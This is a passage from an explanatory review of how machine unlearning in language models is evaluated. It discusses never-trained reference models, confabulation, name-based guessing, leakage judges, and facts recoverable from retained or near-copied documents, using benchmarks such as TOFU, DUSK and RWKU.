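Fine-tuning on only TOFU's retain set teaches a model the opposite. The set contains at least 3,600 question-answer pairs about invented authors. Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to make the answers detailed and self-contained, and to put the author's full name in every question. The training data thus pairs thousands of questions about people the model has never read about with confident answers, which are correct only because GPT-4 invented the facts. Questions about the forgotten authors have exactly the same form. Gekhman and colleagues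 cite work by Kang and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions in the style of the responses they trained on for other unfamiliar questions. TOFU's reference model should therefore confabulate, even if its base model was a chat model that used to abstain.

Such a made-up answer is poor evidence of how a commercial assistant trained to admit ignorance would respond if its developer pretrained it again without a person's biography and repeated all the later training.

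### What drilling in new facts does to old ones

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also damage answers about familiar ones. Gekhman and colleagues reported this in 2024 after fine-tuning a version of PaLM 2-S only on facts that were new to it. When training stopped early, the model still answered 95.6 percent of the questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning. After 50 passes through the data, when it had learned the new facts, the share had fallen to 55.8 percent. Answers also got worse on kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers with no basis in its existing knowledge.

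In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same damage in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, but their results point to another cause. They trained a model on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real places the model already knew fell by 10.3 percentage points when the invented places had realistic names and by 2.1 points when they had random identifiers. With a million new facts, it fell by 39 points with realistic names and by at most 4 with identifiers.

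Both versions trained on the same number of confident answers, so a general tendency to answer can't explain the difference. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that learning a fact about one name mostly disturbs stored facts about similar names. In their mathematical account, which treats the model's memory as a table of associations, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how much its internal representations of the two names overlap.

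TOFU's invented authors have realistic names, so its fine-tuning may disturb what the base model knew about real people, in both the full model and the reference. Kaplan and colleagues measured the damage only on questions that the original model could answer, so their experiment doesn't settle how fine-tuning affects questions about people the model doesn't know. The older explanation may still hold for confabulation about them.

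In the main experiment, ordinary fine-tuning cut accuracy on known facts by about 15 points. Self-distillation, which keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy, reduced the drop to about 2 points while still teaching the new facts.

### Internal signals for known and unknown names

A model can abstain selectively only if something inside it distinguishes names it has facts about from names it doesn't. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal in Gemma 2 using sparse autoencoders. These small networks break up a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into many directions, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time.

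The researchers collected basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked the model about several attributes of each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each latent, they calculated how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse. They scored each latent by this difference on the type of name where it was smallest, and chose the latents with the highest scores.

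One of these latents is active on names like Michael Jordan and "12 Angry Men", and another is active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented film "20 Angry Men". The known and unknown labels aren't perfect, because a lucky guess can make an unknown name look known. As a check, the researchers used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unknown-name latents were more active on those.

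To find out whether the signals affect what the model does, they added one of the directions to its activations at the end of a name, a technique called steering:

new activation = old activation + α · direction.

The number α sets the strength of the steering. They put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model, which has about 2 billion weights. The unmodified model refused to answer some of them. Steering towards the unknown-name direction raised refusals to nearly 100 percent and made the model refuse to answer about a famous basketball player too. Steering towards the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly. In one case, the unmodified model declined to answer about Wilson Brown, but the steered model invented an answer.

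They also edited the weights so that no part of the model could write to the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than the steering that the model normally relies on the signal, because the steering used a push about twice the size of the activation itself. The effects were similar but weaker in a Gemma model with about 9 billion weights and a Llama model with about 8 billion. All three are small models from 2024, and current assistants may depend on these signals to a different degree.

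The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, but the directions they found also controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training linked abstention to a distinction the base model already made. This fits the difference between the pipelines. A never-trained base model may well have an active unknown-name signal for "Ilona Derzsi" and still name a town, because nothing in pretraining taught it to abstain when that signal is active.

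The signal also affects how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2, certain components retrieve a person's attributes by attending to the name, and they attend to it less when the name is unknown. Steering towards the unknown-name direction weakened their attention even for known names. Asking the model directly is less informative, because it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names when Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it was sure it knew them.

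If these signals control abstention, the model could confabulate about a stranger whose name looks familiar but say "I don't know" about one with an unusual name. Suppose the retain set contains many articles about another writer called Derzsi. Her surname might activate the known-name signal for Ilona too, and the model would then answer without having any facts about Ilona. The Wilson Brown case shows that artificially activating this signal can make the model do this, although the average effect on refusals was small. Resemblance to a known name isn't always enough, since the misspelling "Michael Joordan" still activated the unknown-name latent.

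### Making a known person look unknown

Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use these signals to replace the missing reference. They assume that a never-trained model would process a forgotten person's name much as the original model processes an invented one. For example, one could estimate the never-trained model's activations for "Who is Harry Potter?" from the original model's activations for "Who is Jaime Vasquez?", where Vasquez is an invented person.

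Their method looks for latents that are active much more often on known names than on unknown ones, or the other way round. The unknown names come from sources like TOFU. It then adjusts the weights to minimize

loss = Σ max(z_j + c, 0) over known-name latents + Σ max(c − z_j, 0) over unknown-name latents,

where z_j is the strength of latent j on the last token of the person's name and c is set to 1. The loss reaches zero once every known-name latent is at −1 or below and every unknown-name latent is at 1 or above. Training then has nothing left to change. Plain gradient ascent has no such stopping point, which is one reason it can wreck a model.

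Yamashita and colleagues tested the method on 100 real people from RWKU. For each method, they stopped training before accuracy on other people fell by more than 10 percent. In the 8-billion-weight chat version of Llama 3.1, accuracy on the 100 targets fell from 81.1 to 46.8 percent, while accuracy on other people fell only from 83.9 to 83.5 percent. The best competing method left accuracy on the targets at 56.9 percent. The 9-billion-weight chat version of Gemma 2 still answered 57.1 percent of questions about the targets correctly.

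These scores are far from what one would expect for people a model has never read about. The modified Llama model answered 37.9 percent of plain questions correctly but 56.3 percent of prompts designed to get around the forgetting, so much of the information was still in the weights. On RWKU, a model that invents a birthplace scores as well as one that abstains. Since both models had chat training, stronger unknown-name signals may have made them abstain more often. In a base model, the same change might just produce more confabulation.

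Nobody compared the results with a retrained model, and Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that using an invented name is not a rigorous substitute for retraining. Their forget set contains every training document that names the person, so it would remove much more than a single biography, including the festival programme. Even without those documents, a model could take Derzsi's name as a hint that she is Hungarian. Replacing "Ilona Derzsi" with "Jaime Vasquez" would remove that hint, and a model that would have guessed Budapest might guess Madrid instead.

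## How often does it guess right?

A model that never trained on any text about Ilona Derzsi may still name her country correctly, because her name suggests it. TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, lets researchers count such answers. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights. The full model had trained on all 200 authors. The never-trained model, a retain-only fine-tune, had trained on all but the 20 authors in the forget set. Both answered the 400 questions about those 20 authors. A judge found leaked information in 98.25 percent of the full model's answers. It also found leaks in 23.75 percent of the never-trained model's answers, or 95 answers, although that model had never trained on the facts in them.

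Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite each question in five indirect ways that left out the author's name. For example, "What is the profession of Elvin Mammadov's father?" became "What career did the parent of a male Azerbaijani novelist pursue?" Many people could fit such a description, so even the full model rarely gave the forgotten author's details. It correctly answered "paramedic" to that version, but answered "librarian" and "roofer" to others. The full model's leakage rate on indirect questions was 15.60 percent, compared with 3.60 percent for the never-trained model.

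GPT-4o was also the judge. It received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's answer. The majority of five verdicts decided each case, though a caption in the paper gives the number as three. An answer counted as a leak only if it contained a specific fact that matched the correct answer, was missing from the question and was hard to guess from it. It also had to be a fact that the model could not plausibly have produced without having seen the correct answer. The judge's instructions were to ignore details that anyone could infer, such as an author's gender.

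The never-trained model had seen none of the 400 answers, so none of its responses should have met the last condition. But the judge had no information about the model's training data and could only infer memory from how closely a response matched the answer. It was wrong about memory in all 95 cases, though it may have been right about the content in many of them, because a response can match on something specific for other reasons. The 23.75 percent is also not quite the share of correct answers, because it leaves out correct guesses that the judge classed as easy and can include responses that match on one detail and get the rest wrong.

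### Why a quarter of the answers matched

Some of the flags look like mistakes by the judge. When asked what inspiration Elvin Mammadov drew from his home city, Baku, the never-trained model mentioned its rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere. The correct answer mentions its rich culture, its history and its bustling life. The judge should have treated this as a guess, because the question names Baku and much the same words could describe almost any capital. However, the judge's instructions for borderline cases conflict. It must clear any answer that a model could reasonably write from the question alone, but it must also flag any answer that shares a fact with the correct one, and the Mammadov answer meets both conditions.

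Long answers make this problem worse. Maini and colleagues asked GPT-4 for detailed answers when they made TOFU, and models trained on the dataset learn to write that way. Suppose an answer contains four separate details, each with a 7 percent chance of matching by luck. The chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.93⁴, or about 25 percent. If a judge counts any match as leakage, the measured rate would be close to the one Kim and colleagues found, even though the model gets each detail wrong 93 percent of the time.

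Other flagged answers suggest patterns common to the answers about retained and forgotten authors. Asked whether any of Adib Jarrah's works had been adapted for the screen, the never-trained model answered no, and added that his rich, layered narratives would make a future adaptation unsurprising. The correct answer is also no, followed by praise for his "rich narratives" and their potential for the screen. "No" is a safe guess for a little-known author, but the question doesn't call for a compliment, so the matching compliment is stronger evidence of a shared pattern. It most likely comes from GPT-4, which wrote the answers for all 200 authors and probably ended similar ones in the same way. A model trained on 180 of the authors could learn the pattern and apply it to the other 20.

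Kim and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, attributing the matches to similarities between the retained and forgotten examples. They suspect that fine-tuning on a narrow task strengthens the effect. The way TOFU was built supports this explanation. Maini and colleagues fixed only some attributes in advance and left GPT-4 to make up most of the rest, including what inspired an author, which other genres the author tried and whether the books became films. Three of the four flagged answers that Kim and colleagues print are about these matters. The fourth is about gender, which was fixed, but the question asks what Hsiao Yun-Hwa "identifies as in terms of gender". People seldom use that wording about someone they assume to be simply a man or a woman, so it hints at the answer, that she is part of the LGBTQ+ community.

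A third possible source of the matches is the author's name, which appears in most of the direct questions. There is little sign of this in the published examples, none of which asks about a birthplace or anything else a name would obviously suggest. The indirect questions leave the name out, so they are a rough test of this. If names were the main source of the matches, the never-trained model should lose a larger share of its score than the full model on the indirect questions. But its leakage rate is 24 percent of the full model's on direct questions and 23 percent on indirect ones. This is weak evidence, because many indirect questions mention a nationality, which gives much of the same information as the name.

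The base model may also have been contaminated before fine-tuning. *OBLIVIATE* (2025), a paper on another unlearning method, warns that leakage from text generated by GPT-4 may keep TOFU's reference from being a perfect standard, but doesn't measure the leakage. Asking Llama 3.1 8B the 400 questions before any fine-tuning would be a simple check, but Kim and colleagues don't report that result. On the evidence they give, a lenient judge and GPT-4's repeated habits explain the examples best. Kim and colleagues don't break down the 95 flags by type of question, so it's unclear how many came from each source. With only 20 forgotten authors, the rate might also be noticeably different for another 20.

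### How the clues got into the data

TOFU's names do carry information, whether or not they account for many of the flags. Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to give each author "a random name based on place born, gender, and year of birth". A model that answers questions about the author can reason the other way, from the name to the place. By Bayes' rule,

P(place | name) ∝ P(name | place) · P(place).

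A name that is common in one place and rare elsewhere therefore points strongly to that place. For example, GPT-4 produced the name Hsiao Yun-Hwa for Taipei and Elvin Mammadov for Baku. Real populations include migrants, their children and people with foreign names, so TOFU's names may reveal more about their owners than real names do.

Guessing is also easier, even without clues from names, when one value in a dataset is much more common than the others. In TOFU's first draft, the fictional authors' births clustered around 1975 and many were in August. Most of the authors had gone to university, and their writing style was "magical". A model asked when any of them was born could have answered "August 1975" and often been at least partly right. The attributes specified in advance for the final version were meant to prevent this.

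Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem with DUSK, a benchmark of invented professors whose profiles were also written by GPT-4. In their first draft, nearly 40 percent of the graduation years were 2010. The profiles were also heavily skewed toward Canadians, which affected birthplaces and universities. Jeung and colleagues changed the prompt four times, naming under-represented categories and drawing values such as graduation years evenly from a reasonable range. This made the profiles much more varied.

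Each of these corrections covers a single attribute that someone thought to check. Birth years and nationalities are easy to count, but a tendency to praise an author's potential for the screen can also produce a match and is much harder to notice.

### The arithmetic of a guess

How often a guess is right depends on how concentrated the possible answers are and on how the model chooses among them. Let P(v | name) be the proportion of people with a certain kind of name for whom the true answer is v, and suppose that the model has learned these proportions exactly. With greedy decoding, the model always gives the most likely answer, so

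chance of being right = max P(v | name).

With sampling, the model picks each answer v with probability P(v | name). The truth is v with the same probability, and the two are independent once the name is known. The chance that both are v is the product of the two, and adding up over all possible answers gives

chance of being right = Σ P(v | name)².

Suppose that 70 percent of people with names like Derzsi's come from Hungary, 20 percent from Romania and 10 percent from Slovakia, and that the model's probabilities match these shares. Greedy decoding always answers "Hungary" and is right 70 percent of the time. Sampling is right 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, or 54 percent of the time. The model is the same in both cases, so the 16-point difference comes entirely from the decoding rule. When the probabilities match the real shares, greedy decoding never does worse than sampling, and the two are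 equal only when all the possible answers are equally likely. An unlearned model and its reference therefore have to use the same decoding rule, or their scores can differ even if the models are identical.

The percentages are averages over many people. For one person, the result can look very different.

| Person's true country | Right with greedy decoding | Right with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 100% | 70% |
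| Romania | 0% | 20% |
| Slovakia | 0% | 10% |
| Average over all such people | 70% | 54% |

With greedy decoding, a never-trained model gives Hungary as Derzsi's country every time. It is therefore always right if she is from Hungary and always wrong if she is from Romania. It appears to have retained everything about her in the first case and unlearned everything in the second, although it was never trained on her biography.

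By the same formulas, a model guesses right more often when a benchmark's answers are skewed. If 40 percent of DUSK's professors had graduated in 2010, a model could have answered "2010" to every question about graduation years and been right 40 percent of the time. If the years were spread evenly over 20 possibilities, it would be right 5 percent of the time under either decoding rule.

Real models learn the proportions P(v) only roughly. If a model gives each answer v probability Q(v), sampling is right with probability Σ P(v) · Q(v), and greedy decoding is right as often as the answer with the highest Q(v) is true. A model that gives "Slovak" most of the probability for people called Derzsi would score 10 percent with greedy decoding, so the guessing rate has to be measured on a real model.

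### What real models infer from names

Guessing nationality from a name is the best-measured case. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 7,534 names written in the Latin alphabet, asking it to choose among 99 nationalities. With a plain instruction and no examples, its first choice was right for 75.9 percent of names, and the correct nationality was among its first five choices for 87.7 percent. Asking it to check and revise its answer raised first-choice accuracy to 77.6 percent.

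The model may have trained on text about some of the people with those names, and Inoshita did not test for this. A simpler program gives an idea of how much the spelling alone reveals. It used only short sequences of letters and had trained on about 60,000 other names with their nationalities, so it couldn't have recalled facts about anybody. It was right 48.1 percent of the time. The model scored 28 points higher, which could come from a better knowledge of naming customs, from memories of particular people, or from both. A never-trained model would keep its knowledge of naming customs but have no memories of the person in question, so its accuracy might lie anywhere between those two scores.

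GPT-4.1-mini's errors suggest that it picks the most common answer. It took Jordan Williams, who is Welsh, for an American, and Francis Zé, from Cameroon, for a Frenchman. When it got the nationality wrong, it still chose a country in the right region 43 percent of the time, according to Inoshita's error table. The paper's text gives 86.2 percent, but that figure includes correct answers. Someone's region or first language would therefore be even easier to guess than their nationality.

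Inoshita cites work by Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo on how language models infer gender, race and social status from names, but gives no accuracy rates from it.

Email addresses seem more private, but people often build them from their names. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, studied mGPT, a family of multilingual models. Its training data is public, so they could check whether a given address was in it. They gave the models real names in 32 languages, in prompts like "The email of … is". The largest model, with 13 billion weights, produced 172 correct addresses, or 0.06 percent of its attempts. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, and nearly all the letters before the @ sign came straight from the person's name.

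To measure how much of an address a prompt reveals, Luo and colleagues found the longest run of characters that the prompt shares with each part of the address. They divided the length of each run by the length of the part and averaged the two results, giving longer parts more weight. Suppose Derzsi's address is ilona.derzsi@gmail.com and the prompt is "The email of Ilona Derzsi is". Without spaces, dots and the ending ".com", the prompt contains all 11 letters of her name and four of the five letters of "gmail", because "email" contains "mail". The score is 15/16, or 0.94. When the researchers kept only the names and addresses with a score below 0.36, the average in their data, the model got none right in any language.

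They also ran a test that comes close to using a never-trained model. They collected 16,826 more cases and removed every address in the training data. At each level of overlap, the model produced these unseen addresses about as often as the ones it had trained on. A correct address was therefore almost no evidence that the model had processed it. The mGPT models are small by current standards, and larger ones might memorize more and so produce addresses they had trained on more often than unseen ones.

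The overlap score detects only copied letters. "Derzsi" and "Hungarian" have almost nothing in common as strings, so the score would rate a question about her nationality as nearly free of clues, even though her name strongly suggests the answer. One advantage of building a never-trained model is that its guesses reflect both kinds of clue.

### Reading a forgetting score

The harder a fact is to guess, the more strongly a correct answer suggests that the model remembers it. Suppose a model always answers correctly when it remembers the fact. If guessing would be right 70 percent of the time, a correct answer is only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as likely from memory as from a guess. For a birthday that nothing hints at, it is 365 times as likely. So an unlearned model that still names Derzsi's country may have forgotten her completely, but one that still gives her exact birthday almost certainly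 has not.

The same reasoning applies to a benchmark's overall score. If L stands for a leakage rate, the most that retraining could remove is L(full) − L(never-trained), and the share of this that an unlearning method removes is

(L(full) − L(unlearned)) / (L(full) − L(never-trained)).

The table applies this to four of the methods that Kim and colleagues tested. The simplest is to tell the model in a prompt that it knows nothing about the subject. RMU scrambles the model's internal representations of the forgotten material, and NPO trains the model to give the forgotten answers a lower probability. Their own method, CURE, leaves the model unchanged but adds a component that checks each answer for leaks and rewrites the ones that leak. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

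| Model | Leakage, direct questions | Leakage, indirect questions | Share of removable leakage gone, direct | Share of removable leakage gone, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 98.25% | 15.60% | 0% | 0% |
| Never-trained model | 23.75% | 3.60% | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt | 58.50% | 22.35% | 53% | −56% |
| RMU | 4.00% | 14.55% | 127% | 9% |
| NPO | 8.50% | 3.15% | 120% | 104% |
| CURE | 2.25% | 4.80% | 129% | 90% |

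CURE cuts leakage on indirect questions by 69 percent. Retraining would cut it by 77 percent, so CURE achieves 90 percent of that reduction, even though nearly a third of the original leakage remains. RMU has only 4 percent leakage on direct questions but removes almost none on indirect ones. Three of the methods leak less than the never-trained model on direct questions. Removing the forget set's influence can't explain the extra reduction, so something else must be suppressing or replacing answers the model would have guessed. With NPO, part of the reason is damage to the model, since its score on questions about the retained authors fell by half.

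Many papers still treat a lower score as better. For example, *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) marks lower word overlap with TOFU's forgotten answers as better, and six of the existing methods in its table score between 36 and 46 out of 100. Without the reference's own score, readers can't tell from those figures which method comes closest to retraining. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) also measures word overlap but trains a reference for each of TOFU's forget sets. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) uses TOFU's original test, which lowers a model's score for differing from the reference in either direction.

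An unlearned model can retain private facts that its reference never had, even when their average scores match. Suppose both answer 24 percent of the questions correctly. The reference may get its 24 percent from nationalities and other easy guesses, while the unlearned model abstains on those but correctly gives a quarter of the birthdays and street addresses. To detect this, researchers have to compare the two models question by question, or at least separately for each kind of fact.

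Another approach is to test only what nobody can guess. Luo and colleagues recommend counting an address as memorized only if the prompt reveals little of it. *Forget What Comes Next* goes further in one test and uses random noise as the text to be forgotten. The scores of a model that never trained on the noise follow a known distribution, so the test needs no reference model. But such tests miss guessable facts that a model has memorized. A model may have memorized from Derzsi's biography that she is Hungarian, for example, and these tests would not check whether that memory is gone.

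## What does it learn from the documents that stay?

If the festival programme is still in the retain set, a never-trained model can learn from it where Ilona Derzsi was born. Retained documents can also reveal her birthplace indirectly. For example, one might name her childhood school, and another might mention that the school is in Budapest. The retain set might also include a bookshop's web page that copies the deleted biography with a few words changed, so the model can still reproduce most of it. Researchers have run controlled experiments on each of these situations.

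### Facts that other documents restate

Jeung and colleagues built DUSK, the benchmark of invented professors, for deletion requests in which the forgotten document overlaps with others. Each of the 120 professors has a profile of 20 questions and answers, on subjects from birthplace to office number. The team wrote up the profiles as five documents in different styles: career timelines, feature stories, interviews, news reports that put the key facts first, and lists. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also covers 12 who appear nowhere else. Each document therefore describes 72 people, and the other four repeat the facts about 60 of them.

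Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on all five documents (the full model) and a second copy on four of them (the never-trained model). They then asked both models about the professors. On the shared professors, the never-trained model scored 98.3 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers, and the full model scored 98.6. On the 12 professors found only in the removed document, the never-trained model scored 5.2 and the full model 83.8.

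A correct unlearned model should, by definition, behave like the never-trained model, so it should also answer almost perfectly about 60 of the people in the removed document and get almost nothing right about the other 12. If one of the 60 had asked for the deletion and then tested the model, he would probably conclude that the developer had ignored his request. Asking about his birthplace or office number can't show him otherwise, because the right answer is the same whichever document it comes from.

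The wording of the removed document is a better test. In DUSK, the five documents tell the same facts in different words, so a correct unlearned model should keep the facts but lose the removed document's phrasing. Jeung and colleagues check this by giving the model the beginning of a passage from that document and comparing its continuation with the original text.

Another common check can mislead. It compares how predictable the removed document is to the model with how predictable new text of the same kind is. In DUSK, the new text is profiles of 120 other professors. The removed document should be more predictable even to a never-trained model, because that model has learned the facts about most of the people in it. An auditor with no reference model could mistake this difference for a trace of the removed document. Jeung and colleagues therefore measure how far an unlearned model's result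 on this check is from the never-trained model's.

They also tested nine unlearning methods. Some combine gradient ascent or NPO with either ordinary training on the retain set or a penalty for changing the model's predictions on it. The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights. TAU applies gradient ascent to the most strongly memorized examples before doing the same subtraction.

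| Model | Facts only in the removed document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in the kept documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Never-trained model | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient ascent, with retain-set training | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with prediction penalty | 24.9 | 56.2 | 57.4 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
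| NPO, with retain-set training | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 |
| NPO, with prediction penalty | 30.4 | 52.7 | 52.8 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 |

None of the nine methods comes close to the never-trained model. Gradient ascent removed the most, but it still left a score of 24.3 on facts that should be gone, and it halved the score on the shared facts. For eight of the methods, scores fell proportionally more on the shared facts than on facts found only in the retained documents. For RMU, both fell by about a quarter. Four retained documents support each shared fact, but the shared facts also appear in the forget set, so a method that suppresses everything in that set suppresses them too.

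The ranking of the methods is less reliable. Jeung and colleagues stopped each method after the first pass through the data that brought its score on facts found only in the kept documents below 70. They wanted to compare the methods at a similar level of damage, but the scores at that point ranged from 50.7 to 69.6. Plain NPO happened to stop just under 70, while NPO with retain-set training stopped far below it. This makes the extra training look harmful, when that run may only have overshot the cutoff.

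### Facts that scattered hints imply

A document can hint at a fact without stating it, so that a model could learn the fact only by combining that document with others. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do this during training. They had in mind a developer who deletes every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data but leaves hints behind.

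Researchers gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between these cities and known ones. One statement put City 50337 at 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, which places it somewhere on a huge circle around Sydney. The distance from a second known city leaves at most two points, where the two circles cross, and a third distance usually settles which is right. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so a coded city couldn't be identified from a close neighbour. Each model trained on 5,045 statements about each coded city, none of which included its real name.

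The models then had to answer questions, such as which country City 50337 is in and what people commonly eat there, without writing out any reasoning. They consistently gave the right answers a higher probability than they gave the same answers for a different coded city, so a model that always answered "France" would not have passed. When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. The researchers concluded that the models probably work out the city during training, rather than recalling the distances when asked.

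No document contained the statement "City 50337 is Paris", so these are never-trained models for it. If a developer had trained a model on that statement and later had to remove it, a correct unlearned model should still name Paris as long as the distances stay in the retain set. A user who got that answer would probably assume that some document states it, and could search the training data without finding one.

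It is much less clear how often this happens with real deletion requests. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models that have to learn something complicated. In another of their tasks, models had to work out mathematical functions from examples of inputs and outputs, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they tested both on, so more capable models may do better still. But they didn't look for the smallest number of hints that works. We can infer little from success with 5,045 statements of one kind about what a model could learn from the two or three hints that might remain about a private person like Derzsi.

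### Facts that follow by a rule

Two facts can be enough to work out a forgotten one when a simple rule connects them. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) give an example from an invented family in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Suppose someone wants a model to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model has also learned that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Anyone who gets those two facts out of the model can infer the forgotten one, even if the model never outputs it.

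Wu and colleagues say that a fact is *deeply unlearned* only if nobody can derive it from what the model still knows. In symbols, let K be the set of facts the model knew before unlearning, U the facts it lost, and Rules a list of rules like the one about Camila's family. Write Closure(K \ U, Rules) for everything that follows from the remaining facts. Deep unlearning of a fact k then requires that

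k is not in Closure(K \ U, Rules).

In the example, the model has to lose the fact about Camila's child and at least one of the two facts about Xavier. Either one will do, so there can be several smallest sets of facts to remove. Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 such sets for more than half of the facts in their data. Removing a single fact could mean removing more than ten others, because the same family relationship can be stated in many ways, such as "Wyatt's father is Xavier" and "Xavier's child is Wyatt."

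Their dataset has 100 invented people, with 400 facts about family relationships, 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models on it and applied four unlearning methods to 55 family facts, one at a time. They then measured the share of a smallest sufficient set that each method removed, choosing the set that favoured the method most, and the share of all the other facts that it kept. No method reached 80 percent on both measures with any of the models. Gradient ascent came closest on Llama 2 7B, keeping 77 percent of the other facts on average when it removed at least 80 percent of the facts it needed to. The method from *Who's Harry Potter?* kept only 7 percent. If the aim was only to remove the one fact, gradient ascent did so with little loss elsewhere.

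Some of the rules allow false conclusions, which makes the task harder than it should be. For example, Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, in which case Camila is not his mother. Under one of the published rules, a woman's husband counts as a child of her parents. An unlearning method would lose marks if it left such a false conclusion deducible.

A never-trained model would fail this test, which is a larger problem for anyone using it to measure unlearning. Suppose the forget set is the single statement about Camila's child, and a smallest sufficient set contains 11 facts. Retraining on the other 699 statements removes at most one of the 11, for a score of about 9 percent. If the new model can still infer the relationship, it has lost none of them and scores zero. That is the correct result by the definition of unlearning. The two facts about Xavier came from statements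 that nobody asked to delete, so a correct unlearned model should retain them and may infer from them who Camila's child is. A user who asks about Camila's child and gets the answer "Wyatt Ross" would probably think the deletion had failed. Asking about Camila's husband and Wyatt's father would at least show that the model had another way to reach the answer.

Wu and colleagues' largest model had 8 billion weights. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on two much newer models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, which have about 27 and 31 billion weights. They used facts about Harry Potter characters that the models had already learned, such as that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. Even if a model no longer recalls this, it may still retain the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley. For each model, Wang and colleagues picked the 100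 learned facts with the most supporting paths, which are chains of other facts from which the chosen fact follows.

They tried to remove the 100 targets alone, then the targets with every supporting fact they could find, and then the targets with a smaller selection of supporting facts. For that selection, they looked for the set of facts that would break every path if removed and in which the model had the lowest total confidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.6 that he is Ginny's, 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.7 that she is Ginny's. The method would remove both facts about Ginny's parents, with a total confidence of 1.3, and keep the facts about Ron's.

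The table gives their results for NPO with added training on the retain set. The damage score is 0 if the model is as confident in the supporting paths as before and 1 if every path is broken. A path counts as broken if the model now gets any fact on it wrong. Nearby facts are facts that don't support the target but are about the same characters or characters close to them.

| Model | Facts to remove | Damage to supporting paths | Nearby facts with the same answer as before |
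|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.56 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and cheapest cut | 0.88 | 89% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.39 | 93% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and cheapest cut | 0.58 | 84% |

Removing everything that supports a fact is possible in these larger models, but it can severely damage them. Plain gradient ascent on Gemma broke every supporting path, but it also changed the model's answer to every nearby question and reduced its score on a test of general reasoning to zero. The minimum cut avoided most of this damage but left more of the paths intact.

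Wang and colleagues treat a high damage score as success, but under the never-trained standard it can be a sign of failure. If the developer deleted only the statements that Ron and Ginny are siblings, a retrained model would still learn the facts about their parents, and the damage score for that target would be close to 0. Yet plain gradient ascent scored 0.80 when it was used to remove only the targets from Qwen3.5-27B. Part of that damage may be legitimate, because some of the 100 targets could also be supporting facts for other targets. The rest is harm to facts that the model was supposed to keep.

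### Passages that survive in near-copies

A model can learn a fact from many documents, but a long passage that it reproduces word for word usually seems to have only one possible source. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. Unlike most of the experiments described so far, theirs reran all of pretraining.

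Liu and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave the model the first 25 tokens of every training document and let it continue, always choosing the most likely next token. If it produced the next 25 tokens exactly, they counted the 50-token passage as completed. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed 151,598 passages. They deleted all of these from the training data and trained a new model from random weights, which still completed about 40 percent of them.

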